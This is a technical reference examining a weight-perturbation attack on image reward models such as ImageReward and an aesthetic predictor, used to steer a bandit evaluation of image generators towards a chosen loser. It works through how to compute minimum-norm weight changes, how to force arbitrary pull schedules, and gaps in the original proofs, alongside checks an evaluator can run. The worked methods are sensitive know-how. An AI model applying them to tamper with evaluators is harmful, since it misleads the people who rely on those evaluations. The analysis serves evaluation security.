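The network's last step has to be linear. If the final output passes through a non-linear function, such as one that maps scores to between 0 and 1, the Hessian no longer shrinks as the network gets wider. Liu and colleagues trained networks with between 30 and a million hidden neurons and measured how much the tangent kernel, the table of inner products between tangent features, changed during training. The kernel would stay constant if the network were exactly linear in its weights. With a linear output, the change faded as width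 grew, but with a softmax or swish output it stayed large at every width. This matters for reward models because many end in a non-linear step, as CLIPScore does.

Every hidden layer also has to be wide, because a single narrow layer between two very wide ones keeps the Hessian from vanishing. In a second experiment, two hidden layers had 10,000 neurons each, and the layer between them had 3 to 1,000. The change in the tangent kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the middle layer's width.

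### A network with two neurons

ReLU is not smooth, so the Hessian bound does not apply to it directly. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights is exactly linear in its hidden weights as long as no unit switches on or off. Once a unit switches, the prediction can be wrong, as in this small example made for this reference.

In this example, the network's output is the sum of two hidden neurons, and the attacker can change only the hidden weights. Neuron 1 has weights (0.9, 0.2) and neuron 2 has weights (0.1, 0.2). Arm 1's first sample is (1, 0), so its score is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Arm 2's first sample is (0, 1), so its score is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. UCB has pulled each arm once, so their exploration bonuses are equal. The attacker wants UCB to choose arm 2 on the third pull.

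Both neurons are active for both samples, so the difference in tangent features is (−1, 1, −1, 1), where the first two entries belong to neuron 1 and the last two to neuron 2. The smallest weight change that closes the gap of 0.6 in the linearised model lowers each neuron's first weight and raises its second by s = 0.15.

| Change to each weight (s) | Norm of δ | Predicted scores, arm 1 and arm 2 | Actual scores, arm 1 and arm 2 |
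|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.75 and 0.70 |
| 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.73 | 0.73 and 0.73 |

The prediction is exact up to s = 0.10, where neuron 2's first weight reaches zero. Beyond that point, neuron 2 is off for arm 1's sample, so lowering its weight further doesn't change the score. At s = 0.15, the linearised model predicts a tie, which the attacker would expect to break with a tiny margin. In the actual network, arm 1 is still ahead by 0.05, so the learner pulls it.

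Even the full-trajectory attack loses its guarantee as soon as one prediction fails, because the learner's pulls then depart from the attacker's schedule.

The attacker can still close the remaining gap of 0.05 by recomputing the tangent features at the altered weights. Neuron 2 no longer responds to arm 1's sample there, so the new difference in tangent features is (−1, 1, 0, 1). The attacker then changes each of three weights by a further 0.017, which brings the total norm to 0.325. The smallest change that works in the actual network has a norm of 0.306, only 2% more than the linearised model predicted.

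### How fast the error shrinks

Hosseini and colleagues give the linearisation error as order $1/W_{\max}$, where $W_{\max}$ is the width of the network. They place no condition on the size of δ, although doubling δ roughly quadruples the error in a smooth network. Elsewhere they use the width of the widest layer, which is the wrong quantity if another layer is narrow. Their rate is also faster than the 1/√m rate that follows from the work of Liu and colleagues.

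A rate of 1/width has been proposed for a different quantity, the average change in the tangent kernel during training. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) argued for this rate in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, where an earlier bound had given 1/√width. Their argument rests on a conjecture that they proved only in special cases, but their simulations agreed with it. In networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, the quantity that drives the kernel's change shrank as width increased, with a fitted exponent between −0.98 and −1.03. These results are averages over many random networks, in which positive and negative deviations can cancel, so they may not hold for the single network for which an attacker calculates δ.

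| Source | What shrinks, and how fast | Starting weights | Scaling | Size of the change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Error of the linearisation, 1/width | Random | Not specified | Not specified |
| Liu and colleagues | Hessian, 1/√width of the narrowest layer | Independent Gaussian | Each layer divided by √width, or an equivalent; linear output | Any fixed radius |
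| Chizat and colleagues | Relative curvature, 1/√width for two-layer networks | Random, with contributions that average to zero | Output divided by √width | The change that training produces |
| Dyer and Gur-Ari | Average change in the tangent kernel, 1/width | Independent Gaussian | Each layer divided by √width | The change that training produces in a fixed time |

How fast the error shrinks with the width m depends on the direction of δ and on the activation function. The following estimates are this reference's own and assume one hidden layer, random output weights of 1 or −1, and a single input. If δ changes only one neuron in a smooth network, the error is of order 1/√m, so a rate of 1/m can't hold for every δ of a given norm. However, the smallest δ that achieves the attack points along the gradient and spreads the change over all the neurons. Their curvature errors have random signs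 and mostly cancel, which leaves an error of order 1/m, as Hosseini and colleagues assume.

With ReLU this cancellation fails. To raise a score, the attacker pushes down the neurons with negative output weights, and some of them switch off. Each one that does makes the actual rise smaller than predicted, so the errors all have the same sign. If the input has length 1 and the hidden weights are standard Gaussian, an attack predicted to raise the score by g falls short by about 0.4g²/√m, so reducing the shortfall tenfold takes a network a hundred times as wide. For m = 750 neurons and g = 1, about 11 neurons switch off and the score rises by 0.985 instead of 1.

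Even a 1.5% error is too large for the smallest δ. In the inequalities that determine δ, the scheduled arm wins by exactly the required margin of one millionth, and a shortfall of 0.015 is about 15,000 times that margin. An attacker could require a larger margin, which would make δ slightly larger.

Chizat and colleagues offer a way to think about the error that does not start from width. They studied "lazy training", in which a network behaves like its linearisation throughout training. It occurs when the distance between the network's output and its target, multiplied by ‖H‖ and divided by the squared norm of the gradient, is much smaller than 1. For an attack, the distance to the target becomes the change in score g that the attacker needs. The smallest δ has a norm of g/‖∇f‖, so by the bound above the error relative to g is at most

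$$\frac{g\,\|H\|}{2\,\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

This ratio depends on how the output is scaled. If a network of width m divides its output by m instead of √m, the squared gradient and the Hessian both shrink like 1/m, so their ratio stays constant and extra width no longer makes the network more linear.

### Trained weights and attacks on one layer

These theorems assume random weights, but the reward model an evaluator downloads has already been trained. For very wide networks trained by gradient descent on a squared error, Liu and colleagues argue that the trained weights stay within the fixed distance that their result covers. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, reported excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linearised versions. But Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels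 from Feynman Diagrams*, cite several studies that found considerable deviations from the infinite-width theory.

Chizat and colleagues found that networks that perform well are far from this regime. They trained a widened version of VGG-11, an image classifier, normally and then in a way that forced it to stay close to its first linearisation. It classified 89.7% of test images correctly after normal training and 61.7% after constrained training. For a widened ResNet, another standard classifier, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

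This weakens the theoretical case for the attack without refuting it. The attacker linearises the network at its trained weights, so the attack depends on the curvature there, over a distance of ‖δ‖. A smooth network is nearly linear over a small enough δ, but theorems about random weights don't establish how small δ has to be for a trained network. Hosseini and colleagues offer some evidence that training makes little difference. They attacked a network with random weights by changing a single hidden layer, and the success rates were similar to those for their two trained image scorers.

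Confining the attack to one layer removes the error from products of weight changes, which arise only when the attacker alters several layers at once. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) divides the space of possible weights into cells within which no unit switches on or off for the given data. Inside a cell, the score is linear in the weights of any one layer while the others stay fixed. The remaining errors come only from units that switch, in the altered layer or a later one, and from any other non-linear steps further on.

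The attacker can also check whether units could switch on or off, because a first-layer unit can switch on a given image only if the size of the change to its weights, multiplied by the length of the input, is at least $|u_k^\top X|$. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) uses a condition of this kind to bound the number of units that can switch during training. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) includes a similar result that the on-off patterns of deep networks change little near random weights if the layers are wide enough.

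If the attacker changes only a linear output layer, the approximation is exact. The hidden layers still compute the same features, and the score is a weighted sum of those features, which are also the tangent features. The approximation therefore holds for any network width and any size of δ, and all the results for linear reward models apply, with the last hidden layer's outputs in place of the image. The attacker has fewer weights to change, however, and may need a larger δ. Changing the output layer's constant term does not help because it shifts every arm's score equally.

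### The width experiment

Hosseini and colleagues used synthetic data to test how network width affects the attack. They trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer and attacked each over 100 rounds. The attack success rate reached 100% once the hidden layer had more than about 750 neurons, and they concluded that the attack needs a sufficiently wide layer.

They trained their synthetic reward models for 100 passes through the data with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 1,024 samples and a mean squared error loss. They used 80% of the logged samples for training and the other 20% for validation. The correct score for each sample was its inner product with the mean of the best arm. This is a linear function of the sample, so the networks were learning to imitate the linear reward model from the previous section. A network that scores real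 images has a much harder function to learn, so the threshold of 750 neurons may not apply to it.

The experiment measured how often the attack succeeded, not how far the predicted scores were from the actual ones. The result fits the theory, since wider networks should be closer to linear, but it doesn't show how fast the error shrinks. By the estimate above, errors at 750 neurons should still be far larger than the margin of one millionth. Either the errors happened to favour the attacker in the rounds that mattered, or an attack can count as successful despite a few wrong pulls.

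The experiment also does not show that narrow networks are safe. An attacker who finds that the linearisation fails can switch to the output layer, where the linearisation is exact. A network with 300 hidden neurons has 300 output weights. These would normally be enough to satisfy all 194 inequalities of the full-trajectory attack with three arms and 100 rounds, unless training has left many of the neurons permanently off or duplicating each other.

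### Checking the attack on the actual network

Evaluators can test such an attack without the approximation by adding δ to the real network's weights, rescoring the stored images, and rerunning the bandit from the first round. If the algorithm makes random pulls, they repeat the rerun many times.

The rerun should record the UCB scores from both the linearised model and the altered network in each round. Any difference between them is approximation error until the first round in which they favour different arms. After that round, the learner's pull counts no longer match the attacker's schedule, which can itself make the scores diverge. Comparing the predicted and actual scores of each image separately avoids this confusion. Repeating the comparison with δ halved also helps, because the change in each score should halve if the network is nearly linear over that distance.

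As another check, Chizat and colleagues measured the share of ReLU units that were on for the same inputs before and after training, and treated a value close to 100% as a strong sign that the network was behaving linearly. An assessor can easily adapt this check by comparing the units before and after adding δ. For bandits, this comparison is less informative than a rerun, because a single unit switching on or off was enough to change the third pull in the two-neuron example.

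A failed rerun rules out only the δ that the assessor tried. The attacker can recompute the tangent features at the altered weights and solve again. In the two-neuron example, one correction was enough.

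## How large a change is needed, and what makes it larger or smaller

For one particular set of logged images, a solver finds the smallest successful δ. To see what makes that δ large or small, start with a simpler task. Suppose an attacker wants to change the scores of n logged samples $X_1,\dots,X_n$ by exact amounts $\Delta r_1,\dots,\Delta r_n$ under a linear reward model. Each sample gives one equation, $\delta^\top X_j=\Delta r_j$. Any part of δ at right angles to all the samples would lengthen it without changing a single score, so the smallest solution is a weighted sum of the samples. Solving for the weights gives its norm:

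$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\Delta r^\top Q^{-1}\,\Delta r}.$$

Here Q is the n × n matrix of inner products between the samples. For a linearised network, tangent features replace the samples, and Q is the tangent kernel. The samples must be linearly independent for Q to have an inverse.

In the three-feature example, the first samples of the two arms were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for which Q is the identity matrix. The attack moved their scores by −0.5 and 0.5, so the formula gives $\sqrt{0.25+0.25}$, or 0.71, as before. But an attacker rarely cares about exact scores. Many sets of score changes lead to the same pulls, and the quadratic program finds the one that requires the least manipulation.

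The length of δ is proportional to the score changes, so closing a gap twice as wide takes a δ twice as long. Under UCB, the attacker also has to overcome differences in the bonuses, which don't depend on the gap. A shorter δ is enough when the samples are long and point in different directions. If each sample has d independent features with mean zero and variance one, its inner product with itself is about d, while its inner products with other samples are much smaller. Q is then close to d times the identity, and the length of δ is close to the norm of Δr divided by √d.

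The size of the change needed also depends on the pattern of scores the attacker wants to shift. Patterns that follow the main variation in the data need a smaller change than patterns that don't. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses the network version of this quantity to estimate how far training moves the weights of a wide ReLU network. It compares the real labels of images in MNIST and CIFAR, two standard image collections, with random labels. The real labels lined up much better with the kernel's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the patterns that need the smallest change. By the same reasoning, if one generator's style is a main source of variation, raising the scores of all its images takes a smaller change than raising the scores of an arbitrary half of them.

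### Near-duplicates and frozen layers

Two nearly identical images get nearly identical scores unless the weights change a lot. In a linear model, if two images are a distance ε apart, a weight change δ must have norm at least 1/ε to make their score changes differ by 1. If the images are identical, their scores always change by the same amount.

ReLU networks separate near-duplicates more easily than linear models do, because a few hidden units are on for one input and off for the other. In *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, random weights and inputs of length 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is at most of the order of ε, the distance between the two closest inputs. The hardest pattern of score changes to produce therefore requires a weight change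 at least on the order of 1/√ε, compared with 1/ε for a linear model. This reference's own calculation, using the kernel formula that Arora and colleagues used, gives an example for two inputs at an angle of 0.01 radians. Changing the difference between their scores by one unit requires a weight change of size about 18 when the attacker alters the hidden weights of a very wide network, compared with 100 for a linear model.

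In high dimensions, near-duplicates rarely arise by chance, so in an evaluation they are more likely to come from a generator that repeats its outputs. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, Karhadkar and colleagues' upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue scales as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. With 100 samples, this factor is 0.1 for five features and 0.99 for a thousand. They also proved a lower bound for sufficiently wide networks when no two inputs are too close together or nearly opposite. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar bound for separated data.

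Such a generator interferes mainly with a full-trajectory attack. If it returns the same image every time, its average stays constant, so the attacker can't raise and lower it to fit an arbitrary schedule. An avoidance attack can still work, because it may only need the repeated image to score above or below the others.

The formula also implies that an attacker who can alter only some of the layers needs at least as large a change as one who can alter them all. As Karhadkar and colleagues note for two layers, the tangent kernel is a sum of one matrix per layer, and none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue. Freezing a layer removes its matrix from the sum. In their random network, with a single input of length 1 and a large width, the two layers contribute 1/2 each. Moving the score by 1 then takes a change of norm 1 if the attacker can alter both layers and 1.41 if only one is available.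 Hosseini and colleagues froze all but a small subset of the weights in their two image scorers, so an attacker with access to every weight would need a smaller norm, as long as the linearisation holds.

The norms of weight changes are hard to compare across networks because they depend on how the weights are scaled. For example, a network with 3,000 hidden units may divide its output by √3,000, or it may store output weights that are already smaller by that factor. Both versions compute the same function, but a change of norm 1 to the output weights of the first is equivalent to a change of norm 0.018 in the second.

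### Reversing a single comparison

The change needed to make one arm overtake another is easy to estimate in the setting that Hosseini and colleagues use for their theorem on attack size. In that setting, the arms' mean samples have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Every feature varies independently around its mean with variance 1, and the reward weights w equal the best arm's mean. On average, the best arm therefore scores 1 and every other arm scores 0.

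Suppose the learner has read n samples from each of two arms, so their bonuses cancel. As with explore-then-commit, the norm of the smallest δ is the gap divided by the distance between the two average samples. The squared distance has two sources. The true means contribute 2, and each average adds sampling noise of about d/n. The estimate, which is this reference's own, is therefore

$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 + 2d/n}}.$$

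For 1,000 features and 50 samples per arm, the norm is 0.15. With more samples per arm, the noise averages out and the norm rises towards $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

| Samples per arm (d = 1,000) | Norm of δ | Share of the gap that δ closes on new samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.29 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 50% |
| No limit | 0.71 | 100% |

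The small attacks exploit sampling noise, as the last column shows. The smallest δ points from one sample average towards the other, and at n = 50 about 95% of the squared distance between those averages is noise. This δ closes the whole gap on the logged images, but on new images from the same generators it closes only a fraction n/(n + d), or about 5%, so the best arm would still lead by about 0.95. An attacker who wants the tampered model to rank the arms wrongly on any data has to use the true difference between the arms, which requires a δ with norm 0.71. Shuffling the logged data can also disrupt an attack, because the attack depends on particular images.

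The change has a norm of 0.15, which should be judged relative to the norm of w, here 1. In general, the ratio of the two norms equals the cosine of the angle between w and the observed difference between the arms' average samples. A small change is therefore enough when the arms differ mostly in ways that barely affect the predicted reward. The ratio never exceeds 1, because an attacker can always produce a tie by setting every weight to zero.

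### Variance matters more than the number of features

The d in this estimate stands for the total variance of a sample, which equals the number of features only because each feature has variance 1. For other data, d has to be replaced by the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the features' variances. Write $\Sigma_i$ for arm i's covariance matrix and g for the gap in average score. The cost becomes

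$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{g}{\sqrt{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_2\big)/n}},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are here the arms' mean samples.

This makes a large difference for embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts an image before scoring it. Many systems rescale embeddings to length 1, which keeps the trace from exceeding 1 however many features there are. Suppose two generators' mean embeddings lie 0.3 apart and the learner has read 50 images from each. Sampling noise raises the distance from 0.30 to at most 0.36, which reduces the change the attacker needs by at most 17%. In the unit-variance example with 1,000 features, the noise raised the distance from 1.41 to 6.48 and reduced the change needed by 78%. Low-variance embeddings therefore resist small attacks much better, at least if the evaluator scores enough images.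 With only five images per arm, noise could reduce the change needed by more than half.

This protection holds against an attacker who changes only a linear layer on top of the embedding. An attacker who changes earlier layers works with tangent features, whose variance may be much larger.

Adding features doesn't automatically help the attacker either. Suppose an evaluator stores every feature twice and halves the weights, so that all the scores stay the same. The dimension doubles, but the norms of the smallest δ and of w both shrink by a factor of √2, so the relative size of the attack doesn't change. Additional variation that the reward model ignores does lower it.

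To control a whole schedule of pulls, the attacker also needs this variation to point in many directions. Suppose there are 1,000 features whose variation lies in only ten directions, each with variance 100, and none of these directions affects the original score. The trace is still 1,000, so reversing one comparison after 50 samples still requires a change of about 0.15. But with three arms, all the samples lie in a space of at most 13 dimensions, ten for the variation and three for the means. The attacker can therefore choose at most 13 scores independently, far too few to control an arbitrary schedule of 100 pulls. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect, in which the intrinsic dimension of a model's features governs how selectively someone can edit its weights.

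### The theorems and the dimension experiment

Hosseini and colleagues prove two general results about the full-trajectory attack. Theorem 3.3 says that some δ forces any chosen schedule, with probability 1, whenever d is at least KT and no arm's covariance matrix is singular. For three arms and 100 rounds, that means 300 features. Theorem 3.4 says that the norm of the smallest such δ falls at least as fast as $d^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. It requires independent features with variance 1. The proof bounds the norm by a constant times

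$$\frac{T^{3/2}\sqrt{\log T\,\log d}}{\sqrt{Kd}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-d^{-1/3}-\sqrt{(T-K)/d}}.$$

The constant is unspecified. If it were 1, then for 100 rounds, three arms and 1,000 features, the first fraction would be about 103, and the second would raise the bound to about 175. Since w has norm 1, the bound would allow a perturbation more than a hundred times as large as the weights. It would fall to 1 only when the data had about 26 million features. The theorem describes how the size of the perturbation changes with dimension, but it isn't suitable for estimating how large an attack has to be.

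The change actually needed can be far smaller. Suppose the schedule rotates through the three arms. An attacker can force it by giving all the logged images a score of zero, because UCB then always pulls the arm with the fewest pulls. Tiny differences between the arms' scores settle the ties and add almost nothing to the norm. Setting w to zero would zero all the scores with a change of size 1, but only 99 images affect the 100 pulls, and the minimum-norm formula gives a size of about 0.36 for those. The 0.36 is this report's own calculation and assumes normally distributed features.

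Making the learner avoid the best arm takes an even smaller change, because the attack mainly has to lower the score of the one image the learner has seen from that arm. Before the last pull, a rival arm has to make up the original gap of 1 plus the 2.60 difference in bonus calculated earlier. This gives a norm of about 0.35 for 100 features, 0.11 for 1,000 and 0.036 for 10,000. These estimates also follow the $d^{-1/2}$ rate. They vary somewhat from run to run because a single image's original score varies.

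Hosseini and colleagues tested the effect by increasing the input dimension while keeping 100 rounds and three arms. All the attacks succeeded. Both the Euclidean norm of δ and its largest entry fell rapidly as the dimension rose. In low dimensions, the OSA attack needed a slightly larger δ than the optimal solution, and this difference shrank in higher dimensions. The researchers did not fit a rate to the decline, so the experiment confirms its direction but does not test the exponent in the theorem. It also does not test the theorem's schedule-forcing attack, since OSA only stops the algorithm from pulling the best arm.

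In separate experiments with 1,000 features, attacks on two bandit algorithms designed to withstand corrupted rewards used perturbations with norms of about 0.3 and 0.2. These algorithms choose arms differently from UCB, so the estimate of 0.11 doesn't apply to them directly, but the sizes are similar. Both norms are hundreds of times smaller than the theoretical bound.

The largest entry of δ shrinks as the dimension grows, partly because a δ of fixed norm spread over more weights changes each of them less. This doesn't necessarily make the attack harder to notice, because the original weights also get smaller on average if w keeps a norm of 1. With 1,000 features, a typical weight in w is about 0.03, and an attack of norm 0.11 changes it by about 0.004, or 11%.

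### A gap in the proofs

Both proofs depend on a claim that fails for three or more arms. Each inequality in the full-trajectory attack contains the difference between two arms' average samples. According to the proof of Theorem 3.3, these difference vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. For three arms and 100 rounds, there are 194 difference vectors. All of them are linear combinations of the 99 samples that the learner reads before its last choice, so at most 99 can be linearly independent, whatever the dimension.

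The problem already appears with two steered pulls. Suppose the attacker's schedule has arm 2 twice in a row. The inequalities for the first round contain $S_2-S_1$ and $S_2-S_3$. Arm 2's average then changes to $S_2'$, so the inequalities for the second round contain $S_2'-S_1$ and $S_2'-S_3$. Subtracting within each pair gives $S_3-S_1$ both times, so the four vectors are linearly dependent.

This breaks the argument, because the proof turns the inequalities into equations and relies on independence to solve them all at once. The equations require every arm to tie with every other arm in every round. But if two arms have different numbers of pulls and the learner pulls neither between two consecutive rounds, they can't tie in both, since the difference between their bonuses grows with log t. The proof of Theorem 3.4 also relies on independence, because it divides by the smallest singular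 value of the matrix of difference vectors. That value is zero when the vectors are dependent, so the bound becomes infinite.

The argument works with two arms because there are few enough inequalities. It also works for the trajectory-free attack, because each new inequality involves an average that has not appeared before. Even in these cases, a guarantee with probability 1 requires a stronger condition than a non-singular covariance matrix. A generator that returns one fixed image half the time and a random image otherwise can have such a matrix even though its samples often repeat. If each arm's samples have a probability density, exact repeats have probability zero, and any d or fewer of the samples are linearly independent with probability 1.

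The first theorem's conclusion can be recovered in another way. The following argument is this reference's own. If the 99 samples are linearly independent, the minimum-norm formula applies, and the attacker can give each of them any score. Choosing the scores one by one also lets the attacker set an arm's average to any value after each pull. A simple rule then produces any schedule:

1. After each pull, find the next round in which the schedule calls for that arm. If there is none, use T + 1.
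2. Set the arm's average to minus g times that round number, where g is slightly larger than $\sqrt{2\log T}$.

In every round, the arm that is due has the highest average, at least g above the others. The bonuses always differ by less than g, so UCB pulls that arm.

Suppose there are three arms and six rounds, and after the three opening pulls the attacker wants UCB to pull arm 2 in rounds 4 and 5 and arm 3 in round 6. With g = 2, the averages of arms 1, 2 and 3 before round 4 are −14, −8 and −12, because arm 1 is never due again, arm 2 is due in round 4 and arm 3 is due in round 6. UCB therefore pulls arm 2 in round 4. For UCB to pull arm 2 again in round 5, the arm's average must become −10, so its second image must score −12. Its third image must then score −22 to lower the average to −14. Arm 3 now has the highest average, so UCB pulls it in round 6.

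This argument requires only T − 1 features (99 in the standard case), whereas Theorem 3.3 requires 300. It works for any number of arms, provided the samples have a density.

The $d^{-1/2}$ rate survives too. Assume normally distributed features with variance 1, and d much larger than T. The cost is then at most about the norm of the score changes divided by √d. For a schedule that spreads its pulls evenly, the score changes are at most of order gT, and there are about T of them, so the norm of δ is of order

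$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{d}}.$$

An uneven schedule can require a larger change. If an arm is pulled for half of the run and must then go unpulled for the other half, a single image must score extremely low to pull down an average built from many earlier ones. In the worst case, the $T^{3/2}$ becomes $T^2$. The original proof excludes this case with the assumption that no arm gets more than roughly its equal share of the pulls. That assumption also excludes the most natural use of the attack, which is to promote one arm for nearly the whole run.

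The repaired argument predicts the size of an attack no better than the original. For the rotating schedule with 100 rounds and 1,000 features, its rule would give a δ with a norm of about 115, while setting the logged scores to zero produces the same pulls with a δ of norm 0.36. The rule's δ is larger because it separates the arms' averages by more than any possible bonus, even where the bonuses already favour the scheduled arm. To find out how large an attack on a given evaluation must be, an assessor should solve the quadratic program on the logged data and compare the norm of δ with that of the weights the attacker can alter.

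## Results on image-scoring networks

Hosseini and colleagues also tried their attack on real images, scored by the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. They randomly picked 30 prompts from GenAI-Bench, a benchmark for image generators. For each prompt, five generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3, Kandinsky 3 and Openjourney) produced 100 images each, using random seeds 1 to 100 (a seed is a number that fixes a generator's random choices). Each prompt had its own log of 500 images, for 15,000 images in total.

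Because the seeds are predictable, an attacker who knows the prompts and the exact software settings could regenerate nearly the same images without seeing the evaluator's files.

### Two scorers that end in linear layers

The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input. The repository that Hosseini and colleagues cite, from the non-profit organisation LAION, contains the first version, a single linear layer on top of CLIP. CLIP turns an image into an embedding of 768 numbers (512 in a smaller version), and the layer computes a weighted sum of them. A later version has five layers. In its code, reproduced in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, the programmers disabled the ReLU after each of the first four. Without the ReLUs, the five linear layers are equivalent to one, and NVIDIA's documentation page *image.classifiers.aesthetic* calls the later version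 a linear classifier.

ImageReward takes both the prompt and the image as input. THUDM, the Tsinghua University group that released it, trained it on 137,000 expert comparisons and presents it as a general model of human preference. Hosseini and colleagues use it more narrowly, to measure how well an image matches its prompt. In Xu's (2023) code, *ImageReward.py*, a network called BLIP combines the prompt and the image into 768 numbers, and five linear layers, again with nothing non-linear between them, turn these into a score.

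Hosseini and colleagues froze both networks except for "a small subset" of weights, but they don't name the layer they altered. If it was one of these final layers, the score was exactly linear in the altered weights, so the test involved no approximation. It would then show that the linear attack works on real embeddings, but it would not test whether linearisation works on a large trained network, which only an attack on weights inside CLIP or BLIP could do.

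The choice of layer also determines how much freedom the attacker has. ImageReward's first linear layer has 786,432 weights, but the later layers process its output in the same way for every image, so an attacker who changes this layer can adjust only the 768 weights of the combined linear function. The table gives the figures for each layer, calculated for this reference from the layer sizes in Xu's code. The last column uses the spread of the initial random weights.

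| Layer of ImageReward (inputs → outputs) | Weights | Numbers the attacker can effectively adjust | Norm of the layer before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 → 1,024 | 786,432 | 768 | 1.15 |
| 1,024 → 128 | 131,072 | 768 | 0.47 |
| 128 → 64 | 8,192 | 128 | 0.12 |
| 64 → 16 | 1,024 | 64 | 0.04 |
| 16 → 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.005 |

Forcing an arbitrary schedule of 100 pulls can take up to 99 adjustable numbers. Either of the first two layers would provide many more than that, but the last would not. An avoidance attack has far fewer inequalities to satisfy, so it might succeed even in a small layer.

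### From Stable Diffusion 3 to Openjourney

Hosseini and colleagues report that, for a random prompt, the OSA attack had about an 80% chance of achieving an attack success rate (ASR) between 90% and 100%. That corresponds to roughly 24 of the 30 prompts. With so few prompts, the true share could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%.

The same attack always reached 100% on synthetic data, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is that the real run departs from the one OSA simulates. An attacker could correct for this by replaying the run and adding the missing constraints.

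The paper illustrates one run with the aesthetic predictor. Without an attack, UCB consistently chose Stable Diffusion 3, which had the highest aesthetic scores. With the altered weights, it settled on Openjourney, reversing the evaluation's result. This doesn't show that the attacker could have picked any winner, because OSA always promotes the current runner-up. The maker of a third generator would have needed a different set of inequalities to promote its own.

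The attack on a network with random weights had a similar spread of success rates, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the two trained scorers. However, this result can't show how hard it is to overturn a real difference in quality, because the "best" generator for such a network is the one that its random weights happen to favour.

### What the success rate counts

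The paper never defines ASR. Its results rule out some definitions, however.

ASR seems to measure a share of the rounds, because a single prompt can have an ASR of, say, 93%. UCB makes no random choices on a fixed log, so one attack on one prompt either succeeds or fails as a whole. The only other explanation is that the researchers averaged several attacks per prompt, which they don't mention.

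The paper reports a share of 100% for both UCB and explore-then-commit, but the share can't include every round either. Both algorithms' opening pulls include the best arm, so UCB could avoid it in at most 99 of 100 rounds and explore-then-commit in at most 95.

| Possible meaning of ASR | Could one attack score 93%? | Could explore-then-commit score 100%? | Meaning of 25% without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
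| Share of all rounds that avoid the best arm | Yes | No | Ordinary exploration |
| The same share, leaving out pulls that the attacker can't influence | Yes | Yes | Ordinary exploration |
| Share of runs in which the wrong arm wins | No | Yes | The bandit errs in a quarter of the runs |

The second reading fits best. It is also consistent with the 25% that Hosseini and colleagues measured without any perturbation. In the setting of their theorem, where the best arm leads by 1, UCB should pull inferior arms about 11 times in 100 rounds with three arms and about 20 times with five. (This is our own estimate and ignores random variation in the scores.) The measured 25% is close to the five-arm figure, but the paper doesn't give the number of arms in this test. Alternatively, for attacks with a schedule, if ASR counted matches with a schedule that used four arms equally often in random order,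 an unattacked bandit would also score 25% by chance. The exact definition may be in the code that the researchers published.

If the second reading is right, an ASR above 90% means that the best of the five generators gets only about a tenth of the pulls. Some other generator must then get more than a fifth, so an evaluator who picks the generator with the most pulls will pick the wrong one.

But a high ASR doesn't show how much of the damage the attack caused. The 25% ASR without an attack comes from the random-noise test, and the image test has no equivalent figure. When generators score similarly, UCB spreads its pulls among them even without an attack. Suppose the best of five generators scores 0.3 higher than each of the others. Over 100 rounds, UCB would pull it only about 40 times, so the ASR would be about 60% without an attack. With five equally good generators, it would be 80%.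 Judging the attack requires the pull counts before and after it for every prompt. The Openjourney run provides this comparison for one case.

### The random-noise control

To test whether almost any change to a scoring network's weights would mislead the bandit, Hosseini and colleagues added random noise to the weights instead of a calculated δ. ASR stayed near 25% as they increased the noise, even when its norm exceeded that of the real attack.

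Random noise has little effect because a random vector in 1,000 dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction that would swap two arms. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and 50 samples per arm, a calculated δ of norm 0.15 closes a gap of 1. A random δ of the same norm typically changes the gap by only 0.03, and half the time it widens it. The noise would need a norm of almost 5, about five times that of w itself, to change the gap by a typical amount of 1. At much larger norms, the noise would outweigh the original weights and the bandit would favour an arm at random. With three arms, ASR should then rise towards two thirds, so the flat curve also indicates that the test stopped well short of such norms.

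The control shows that the attack depends on the direction of the perturbation, but few people would expect random noise to do much in high dimensions. A more informative comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would use a perturbation calculated from different images by the same generators. If it worked nearly as well as the real attack, the attacker wouldn't need the evaluator's exact log. If it failed, keeping the log private would be a strong protection.

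### One tampered network and many prompts

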